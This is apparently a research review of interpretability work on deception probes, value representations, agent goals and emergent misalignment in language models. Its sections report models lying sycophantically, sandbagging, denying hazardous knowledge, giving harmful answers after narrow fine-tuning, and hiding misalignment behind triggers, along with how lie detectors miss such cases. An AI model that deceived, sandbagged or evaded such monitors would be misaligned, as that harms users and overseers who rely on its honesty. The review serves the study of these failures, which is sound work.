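where $t$ and $u$ are perpendicular. A probe trained on affirmative statements points along $t + u$, so it gives a true negated statement a score of $\lVert t\rVert^2 - \lVert u\rVert^2$. If $u$ is as long as $t$, the probe performs at chance on negated statements, and if $u$ is longer, it ranks them backwards. Training on equal numbers of both kinds cancels $u$ and leaves $t$, which works for both. The model has a shared representation of truth in this example, and the first probe missed it because of its training data.

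Even a probe that transfers to new topics may not be detecting dishonesty. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's honest and false answers about 12 facts from one domain, such as geography. The probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers in science and history. But *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the answers, and leaves testing it on a different format to future work.

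### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues ran a broader set of transfer tests, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The statements covered definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on any one type of statement had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples of the same type, and carried over well to the other four.

The probes failed on two new sets of lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55. For the first set, sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to that answer. For the second set, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted its true statements as lies, because the user would expect false ones.

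Neither set clearly contains lies in the ordinary sense. A model that switches its answer may have come to believe the new one because an expert disagreed. A truth probe would then be correct not to flag the new answer, even though this is scored as a failure. In the dishonest-person set, a probe that detected only whether a statement was true would have an AUROC near 0, and one that detected only whether it met the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. A score near 0.55 fits neither, so the probes may have detected a mixture of the two, or the unusual prompt may have disrupted them. Probes trained on the dishonest-person set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which suggests that they partly learned to treat truth as a sign of lying.

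A single probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each set as the best individual probes. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists despite the poor transfer. But a pooled probe can succeed even if the directions in different contexts are perpendicular. The result therefore shows that we can read all the labels from one direction, but it doesn't show that the model uses a single direction.

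A steering experiment by Ying and colleagues strengthens this doubt. They first extracted directions that worked across all domains, then removed them and found further directions that worked in one domain but performed near chance in the others. They added both kinds to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as it answered 1,024 factual questions. The domain-specific directions increased the model's preference for the correct answer over an incorrect one by 0.05 on average, measured as a difference in log-probability, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The effects are small, and the general direction may do worse on factual questions because it also contains information about sycophancy. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions that the model uses separately. If so, a monitor could use it to detect the kinds of lie in its training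 data, but it would be poor evidence that the model handles truth the same way everywhere.

Testing the pooled probe on kinds of lie missing from its training data would be more informative. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to other tasks. That transfer is better evidence for a general direction, but Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may still evade a broadly trained detector.

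### Why the angle between probes can mislead

Researchers often treat a small cosine between two probe directions as evidence of separate representations. Ying and colleagues show that a different measure predicts transfer much better. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the activations in the new context. Their measure, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, is

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}} = \text{corr}(w_A \cdot h,\; w_B \cdot h)$$

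The right-hand side follows from the definition of covariance. The measure is simply the correlation between the two probes' readings on the same activations. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and the first has 100 times the variance of the second, the readings have a correlation of

$$\frac{1 - 9 \times 0.01}{1 + 9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.83$$

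The probes differ mostly along a coordinate that hardly varies, so they give similar readings in practice. Across pairs of datasets, a cosine similarity that weights coordinates by how much they vary accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer performance, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Computing the measure requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new context, so the measure can explain a transfer failure but can't predict one before that data exists. A low cosine similarity between the honesty directions for customer service and code review is also weak evidence that a model represents honesty differently in those two contexts.

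The geometry can also change during training. Probes for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59. Developers therefore need to repeat transfer tests after further training, even if the contexts stay the same.

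### Lies with and without an instruction

Researchers can collect lies more easily by asking a model to lie than by waiting for it to lie unprompted. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, describes an influential 2025 study in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on a model instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them where the model deceived without being told to, such as in an insider-trading scenario. One probe read the model's activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No" already filled in. According to Moustafa and colleagues, this probe separated deceptive from control responses almost perfectly. But Ying and colleagues found that both their own probes and probes from earlier work missed sycophantic lies.

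Luikham tested transfer in both directions on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In each scenario, the system prompt stated a fact and the user asked about it. Some prompts instructed the model to be honest, to fabricate an answer or to omit information, while others gave it only an incentive to deceive. In the incentive-only scenarios, GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether the model had deceived the user.

| Training setting | Test setting | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
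|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

The last row is the best result for that direction of transfer, but probes did worse at identifying specific types of deception. When they had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, probes trained on instructed responses recognised only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 99.5% of honest responses.

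The probe may have learned to detect the instruction. Luikham labelled the instructed responses by whether the prompt ordered the model to deceive or to be honest, so a probe could score perfectly by telling the two orders apart. Spontaneous lies lack that cue, so probes trained on them could not use it, yet these probes transferred almost perfectly. The two fabrication directions also had a cosine similarity of 0.519, and the two omission directions 0.435, compared with about 0.011 by chance. The model therefore probably has some shared representation of deception in the two settings.

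Steering worked better the other way, from the instructed setting to the uninstructed one. Without steering, the judge gave responses to the uninstructed fabrication prompts an average fabrication score of 6.2 out of 100. Adding the fabrication direction from the instructed setting raised the score to 84.8, while the direction from the uninstructed setting raised it only to 45.9. The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. At that position, the two settings' directions were nearly perpendicular, and a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception was only 53% accurate. So neither the angle between directions nor the accuracy of a probe predicted which directions would change behaviour.

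The evidence comes from one model in artificial scenarios. Random directions turned an average of 35% of spontaneous fabrications into honest responses, compared with about 97% for the instructed direction and about 86% for the spontaneous direction.

### When a probe ranks lies as honest

Moustafa and colleagues applied probes to four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of tests for lie detectors. They trained the probes on data that included 1,000 responses from another dataset and tested them on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Their results for ordinary linear probes varied enormously:

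| What the model lies about | AUROC, early layer | AUROC, later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Whether it knows how to do a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The information was present, since a probe trained on the last kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.95 on held-out examples, although it read activations after a follow-up question rather than during the response. The earlier study that introduced Liars' Bench also found an AUROC of 0.12 on this kind of lie, for a different probe and model. Moustafa and colleagues' linear probe had a less extreme but still reversed AUROC of 0.35 in Gemma-2-27B.

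Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of direct fabrication is inverted when the model falsely denies hazardous knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the probe responds to caution or refusal. In this test, the lies deny knowledge and the honest responses admit it. A denial resembles a refusal, which a probe trained on ordinary conversations may classify as honest. Testing the probe on honest denials and confident lies about hazardous topics would help separate the two explanations. A probe that treats caution as honesty should classify both correctly, but if the representation of deception is inverted on these topics, the probe should get both wrong.

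More variety in the training data did not fix the problem. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations did not give the best result on any of the four tests. Ying and colleagues' joint training worked much better, but they tested it on the same kinds of truth and lies used in training. Moustafa and colleagues' tests are closer to the conditions in which a lie detector would be used.

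*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) proposes giving up on a universal deception detector. It compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Using the single best probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUC by 0.032, while choosing a probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. But on synthetic data, targeted probes often beat the baseline when the researchers knew the type of deception in advance. These gains suggest that "deception" covers several properties, though different probes might also succeed by detecting different accidental cues.

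Other evidence suggests that the probes cause more of the failure to transfer. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three deception datasets held out from training. They restricted each probe to a few principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. With the right components, the probes did almost as well on the held-out datasets as probes trained on those datasets, so the training data already contained a direction that would transfer.

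It is hard to choose the components without already knowing which ones transfer. Yoo and Skapars gave a language model examples with very high and very low readings on each component and asked whether the examples suggested a form of deception that would transfer. Using the highest-scoring components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best possible choice of components on an insider-trading test, but only 25% on a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. For insider trading at least, most of the transfer failure seems to come from surface features of the training data.

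### Separating harm from refusal

Probes for harm can have the same fault. In ordinary chat, models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. A probe trained on such chats to detect harm could therefore learn to detect that the model is about to refuse, and it would still score well in any context where harm and refusal occur together.

The harm direction that Rodríguez and colleagues fitted on chat seems to detect more than refusal, because it still worked when the models had tools and refused far less often. A direction that detected only refusal should have failed on the harmful requests that the models carried out. But the fitted direction worked less well with tools, so it may combine harm and refusal. A cleaner test would also include harmless requests that a model refuses, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. These should score low on a harm probe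 and high on a refusal probe.

Kompella and Mahajan found that harm directions are nearly parallel across languages, which suggests that uneven refusals don't come from the lack of a shared representation of harm.

### From descriptions of values to decisions

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes for values carry over from abstract descriptions to concrete situations. They studied six open models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values, including equality, curiosity, courage and patriotism. For each value, they trained a probe on 720 short passages, half about the value and half unrelated to it. GPT-4o scored each word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it related to the value, and the probe learned to predict these scores.

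The probes were then applied, without retraining, to stories about events and to reasoning about decisions. For example, a story about children who spend hours deciphering a diary from the attic should activate the curiosity probe even if the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models, each probe gave higher readings on texts about its own value than on texts about the others, including the stories and the reasoning. The stories named the values much less directly than the abstract passages did, so recognising a single word is unlikely to explain the result.

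This is good evidence that the models use similar directions for an abstract value and for examples of it. But it tests whether concepts transfer, and a model can recognise equality in a story without favouring equality in its decisions.

Zhang and colleagues added each probe's direction to the activations. This made the models more likely to judge that a story involved the value and to choose the option that fitted the value in a dilemma. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effects. The same direction can therefore influence both recognition and choice, but this doesn't show that it drives the model's choices when nobody intervenes.

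Steering had no noticeable effect on how the models judged the abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as "stable anchors" that resist intervention. They also mention that the models were already almost certain whether each abstract passage concerned the value, which seems a more likely explanation. They had removed such near-certain cases from the stories and dilemmas.

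This difference alone could produce the result. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of judging a text relevant. If every passage starts at 50%, the average rises to 73%. If instead half the passages start at log-odds of 5 and half at −5 (probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%), the average is also 50%, but the same steering raises it only to 50.8%. To test the anchor explanation, researchers would need abstract passages that the models are unsure about.

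### Moving a probe to another model

Consistency across contexts concerns a single model, but researchers have also asked whether a probe for moral reasoning carries over between models. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, for example 40 to duties, 30 to consequences and the rest to the other three. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict this division from the activations of the model doing the reasoning.

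They measured the error with the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction:

| Prediction method | Error on Llama | Error on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the same model | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| Average division for that step | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Probe trained on the other model | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Equal points for every framework | 0.199 | 0.189 |

Moving a probe between models increased the error by 47.6% on Llama and 32.5% on Qwen, compared with a probe trained on the same model. Huang and colleagues tried every layer and reported the best one, but the transferred probes still did worse than a baseline that always gave the average division for that step, without using the activations. The transferred probes did beat an equal division, but they could do this without extracting anything useful from the activations, because a probe's constant term can store which frameworks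 are common overall.

Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the representation is specific to each model, but the test can't support that conclusion. One model's probe can be applied to the other because both models have 8,192 numbers in each activation, but there is no reason to expect those numbers to correspond. If Qwen represented ethical frameworks exactly as Llama does, except for a rotation, the transfer would still fail. A fair test between models, unlike one within a single model, would ignore rotation, for example by first fitting a map between their activations on unrelated text. The result does show that a developer can't simply copy a moral-reasoning probe from one model family to another.

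The labels give more direct evidence about consistency. In GPT-5, Llama and Qwen, the leading framework changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of transitions between consecutive steps, and only 16.4% to 17.8% of responses kept one leading framework throughout. The leading framework received only 36 points on average, so a small shift could replace it, and these changes don't establish that the models' values changed mid-answer. Considering several frameworks may also be good reasoning. In a separate experiment, a step-by-step prompt improved average accuracy on moral judgements only when models could choose their frameworks freely. Anyone claiming that a model "is a utilitarian" in two contexts therefore needs to specify whether they mean the final judgement or each step of the reasoning.

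### Beliefs, goals and actions in agents

For an agent, consistency also depends on whether its beliefs and goals explain what it does. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through text-based mazes towards a goal square. They first tested whether reflecting, rotating or transposing a maze, or swapping its start and goal squares, changed the model's performance. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect, which fits a goal that doesn't depend on the maze's orientation.

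Other changes did affect the agent. In mazes with a locked door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Someone who had seen only the mazes with doors could easily have missed this attraction to keys.

Arghal and colleagues then used probes to decode a map of the maze from the agent's activations. A non-linear probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Its accuracy was highest in 11 by 11 mazes, at 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. A move that looks mistaken might be sensible for an agent that is wrong about the maze, so they also tested whether the agent's moves made sense given the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real maze were optimal on the decoded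 map.

That figure needs a baseline because several moves may be optimal from one square, so a wrong map would sometimes make a wrong move optimal by chance. Overall, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% in the real maze, so the decoded beliefs explained the agent's behaviour less well than the real maze did. Allowing several possible locations for the agent and the goal raised the figure for the decoded maps, but also made any move more likely to count as optimal. In any case, a map that contains the goal square is evidence that the agent has a belief about where the goal is, not that it wants to reach it.

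Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate beliefs from preferences in the same model. They used one maze with a key and a door, and recorded 3,194 decisions. Probes supplied a distribution $q$ over possible states, such as the agent's position and whether it held the key. To estimate how much the agent valued each state, $g(s)$, they looked for values that would explain its moves. The belief-action gap for a move $a$ is

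$$R = \max_{a'}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows. The gap is zero if no other move looks better given the agent's decoded beliefs and inferred values.

After the agent reasoned in writing, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, but its decoded beliefs became less precise. For example, the probe's accuracy at identifying the agent's exact position in held-out states fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

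But vaguer beliefs can shrink the gap by themselves. Suppose moving left has a value of 1 in one state and 0 in another, and moving right has the reverse. If the agent is certain it is in the first state and moves right, the gap is 1. If its decoded belief is evenly split between the two states, both moves have an expected value of 0.5, and the gap is 0. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, and these predicted only 29.2% and 45.2% of the agent's held-out moves, respectively. Random guessing among the four possible moves would predict 25%, so part of the change may come from a better estimate of the agent's preferences after reasoning.

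Their interventions give clearer evidence. When they gave the agent the beginning of its reasoning from another decision, it assigned that decision's move an average probability of about 60% to 67%, and its original move only 13% to 17%. Changing activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction, even though a probe could predict from those activations how decided the agent was. Replacing the activations of up to 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

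Okcu and colleagues point out that the agent may still use the information in ways their edits didn't reach. When they replaced the last 12 tokens, the earlier reasoning stayed in place, so the model could still read its original plan there. A cross-context swap on a reasoning model may therefore fail because the written reasoning restores the old decision, even if the model uses the swapped variable the same way in both contexts.

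## Does a shared direction explain why bad behaviour spreads across tasks?

A language model fine-tuned (trained further) on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also misbehave on unrelated questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is the strongest test case for claims about consistent values because the model's behaviour, and not only a probe's reading, spreads across contexts. If one internal trait such as malice caused all the misbehaviour, a single direction might control it everywhere. Researchers have found directions that nearly do this, but several separate traits with similar effects on the output could produce most of the same results.

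### From insecure code to general malice

In an experiment reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw (described in Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and called for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

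The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

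A control experiment suggests that the flawed code alone didn't cause the broad misalignment. When the requests said the code was for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared, although the code was nearly identical. Emergent misalignment also differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that emergently misaligned models can still refuse such requests.

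Wang and colleagues produced the effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and also by using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it gives much less information about how a malicious assistant behaves than thousands of sample answers do. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the training draws on a representation the model already has.

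The effect does not appear in every model. Nadaf cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. In Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the security-course control did not reduce misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on ordinary insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

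### Three ways to find a direction

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues subtracted a misaligned model's average activations on its aligned answers from its average activations on its misaligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to the original model's activations made that model misaligned. Nadaf reports that removing the direction at every layer cut one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it from two models fine-tuned on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. Directions computed separately from different fine-tuned models had cosine similarities above 0.8 at all but four layers.

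The transfer between models is better evidence than the cosines, because it shows that a second model's behaviour depends on a direction found in the first. But all the models were fine-tuned from one original, so they started with the same representations and later layers.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and recorded how much each feature's average activation rose.
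2. They took 1,000 of the features that rose most and added each one to the original GPT-4o.
3. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment, and checked that subtracting them from misaligned models reduced it.
4. They interpreted these ten by reading the texts that activated them most.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", activated on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a persona. The rise in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the aligned ones. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model's measured misalignment was still zero. The feature could therefore serve as an early warning, but a rise in its activation doesn't guarantee bad behaviour.

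Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training, and that fine-tuning which rewards bad advice strengthens a malicious character that also does other bad things. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar common cause, a "latent control variable" that governs behaviour across tasks. As Nadaf points out, its evidence is correlational, because the paper reports no experiments that add or remove the variable.

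Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found their "persona vectors" without a misaligned model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. The evil vector is the average difference between the model's activations when a system prompt tells it to be evil and when one tells it to be kind. Shifts along these vectors predicted how fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour, and steering along them strengthened or weakened the trait. However, Nadaf notes that negative traits tended to change together, so the "evil" vector may partly represent bad behaviour in general.

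### A shared handle need not be a shared cause

A direction can control misbehaviour in two models even if different traits cause it. Suppose that moving activations along $u$ makes the later layers write harmful text. Bad medical advice makes one model contemptuous of its users, and bad financial advice makes another reckless. Each trait shifts activations by $a$ along $u$ and by $p$ along a direction of its own:

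$$t_1 = a\,u + p\,v_1, \qquad t_2 = a\,u + p\,v_2$$

where $u$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular and have length one. The cosine between the two shifts is

$$\cos(t_1, t_2) = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + p^2}$$

Removing the part of $t_2$ that lies along $t_1$ leaves a shift of $a\,(1 - \cos(t_1,t_2))$ along $u$, so the share of the harmful push that disappears equals the cosine. If $a$ is twice $p$, both are 0.8. This is close to the figures from Soligo and colleagues, although misalignment rates need not be proportional to the push. Two different traits can therefore produce both a high cosine and a successful transfer.

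Steering experiments confirm that a feature that induces misalignment when added to a model may explain little about why fine-tuning causes it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found persona features in four open-weight models fine-tuned on subtly bad medical, legal and security advice. Adding a feature for harmful jailbreak personas to the original Gemma 3 model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect. But the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 couldn't reliably be used to suppress it in the fine-tuned versions.

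Some features that suppressed misaligned answers are implausible causes of them. Strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misaligned answers in the medical version of Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.25%. Fine-tuning had weakened this feature, but expressing uncertainty less politely is unlikely to make a model recommend crimes.

Steering with an honesty direction from an aligned model can also reduce misaligned answers in a fine-tuned one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after fine-tuning on risky financial data. Two ways of steering it towards honesty reduced this to 24.2% and 20.8%. The paper concludes that fine-tuning didn't rotate the honesty direction. The result suggests that the later layers still respond to that direction much as they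 did before fine-tuning, but not that a loss of honesty caused the misalignment.

### Where the directions stop agreeing

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suspected that directions agree across models because the models' training data has the same format. The usual medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice. Li and colleagues compared models trained on these datasets with models trained on code, including some trained on the content of an ordinary dataset in the form of code.

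| Original model | Training data of the two fine-tuned models | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice; financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice; insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice; unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice; medical advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice; aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

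They then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction reduced this rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the code-trained model raised it to 15.28%.

The low cosines are weak evidence of separate causes. In the formula above, the cosine is only 0.1 if $p$ is three times $a$. Two models could share a small component that causes all the harm and still have a low cosine because they differ in a larger, harmless one, such as whether answers contain code. This would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the toxic persona was active in both code-trained and advice-trained versions of GPT-4o. The removal result is harder to explain this way, because removing a direction with a small harmful component should reduce misalignment slightly, but misalignment tripled. The removal probably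 disrupted something that had been limiting the medical model's misalignment. Removing random directions would show whether this effect was specific to the code model's direction.

Li and colleagues propose that misbehaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training data. They measured how far each question was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model gave worse answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They chose the best layer for each model and averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions, so the correlation for single questions is probably weaker. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning predict how aligned the answers will be afterwards.

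The kind of task seems to matter more than the subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), models trained as bad tutors misbehaved much more on tutoring prompts across subjects than models trained to give bad critiques. Good results across subjects would therefore be little reassurance about a move from customer service to code review, which also changes the task.

Similarity doesn't rule out a persona, because fine-tuning could create one that is more active on some prompts than on others. Li and colleagues argue against a persona by comparing fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil. The instructed models' behaviour had almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08), but the correlations for the four models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. For Olmo, the correlation was about as strong with the evil instruction as after fine-tuning. The comparison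 is therefore evidence only against a persona that is equally active on all prompts.

There is also direct evidence that misalignment can depend on context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested common remedies, such as mixing harmless examples into the training data. Models given these remedies could pass the standard tests but still show broad misalignment when a prompt contained certain triggers. A trait can therefore affect many kinds of behaviour and still appear only in some contexts.

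### Looking for the cause before the output

Finding the trait before fine-tuning and then preventing the model from using it would give better evidence of a common cause. Nadaf had the original Qwen model read identical responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code. These subspaces overlapped far more than random ones (0.513 against 0.0008).

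Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This goes further than Soligo and colleagues' result, because Nadaf identified the subspace before introducing any misaligned model into the experiment.

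However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, whose score fell from 0.902 to 0. Removing the subspace may therefore have stopped the model from portraying any bad character, which would prevent every kind of misalignment. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning instead eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Other parts of the activations may carry the rest, or removal may be less effective at that stage.

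The training method also affects whether bad behaviour spreads. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code in two ways. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small addition to the weights, produced broad misalignment and moved activations towards a misalignment direction. Training all the weights on the same data produced no broad misalignment and moved activations the other way. On a second set of prompts, both methods moved activations away from the direction, but full training moved them further. Behaviour and movement along the direction therefore varied together across the two methods. We would expect this if the direction were a common cause of the bad behaviour, but also if it merely reflected the model's output.

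Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of a shared direction. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads by how much each pushed activations towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. To test their effect, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model:

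| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

They also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model into another. On average, this restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' usual effect on the model's preference for a misaligned response. The three models therefore share some internal components as well as a direction. But the test used only nine prompts, and its response pairs all came from the medical model. It also didn't include a model trained on code, the case in which Li and colleagues found that the directions diverged.

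### When agreement in training hides different goals

Goal misgeneralization shows why tests on similar datasets can mislead. It occurs when a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

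"Get the coin" and "go right" predicted the same behaviour in every training level, so no test on those levels could have distinguished them. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins elsewhere.

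Reading the agent's internal estimates of value would not have identified its goal either. The agent had a "critic" that estimated future reward and an "actor" that chose moves. The critic gave high values to positions near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so it was moving right rather than heading for the wall or the coin.

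Emergent misalignment is the opposite surprise, since models behave consistently across contexts where nobody trained them to. The evidence is ambiguous in the same way, because a direction found in models trained to give bad advice could represent misalignment or only bad advice. Testing a model trained on insecure code can separate these explanations, while testing more models trained on bad advice can't. Moving the coin in CoinRun similarly shows whether the agent learned to reach the coin or the end of the level.

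### Telling one trait from several

The mix of misbehaviour provides one test. Let $s_i$ be the strength of a single trait in model $i$, and let $b_j$ be how much the trait encourages behaviour $j$. As long as the rates are low, the increase in each behaviour should be roughly

$$r_{ij} \approx s_i\, b_j$$

If fine-tuning datasets only turned one trait up or down, the ratio between any two behaviours, such as deception and toxicity, would be the same for every dataset used to fine-tune a given original model. If the ratios differ, the datasets must do more than that.

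Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours in eight models, using 13 training datasets and 3,202 test items. They excluded items on the subject of the training data, so a model trained on insecure code was not counted as misaligned for writing malware. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ widely in which behaviours they showed. Wang and colleagues saw this in GPT-4o, where versions trained on code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while versions trained on advice gave more harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did lead to factual errors. These results suggest that a single trait is not the whole explanation, but they are consistent with a shared trait combined with separate effects of each dataset.

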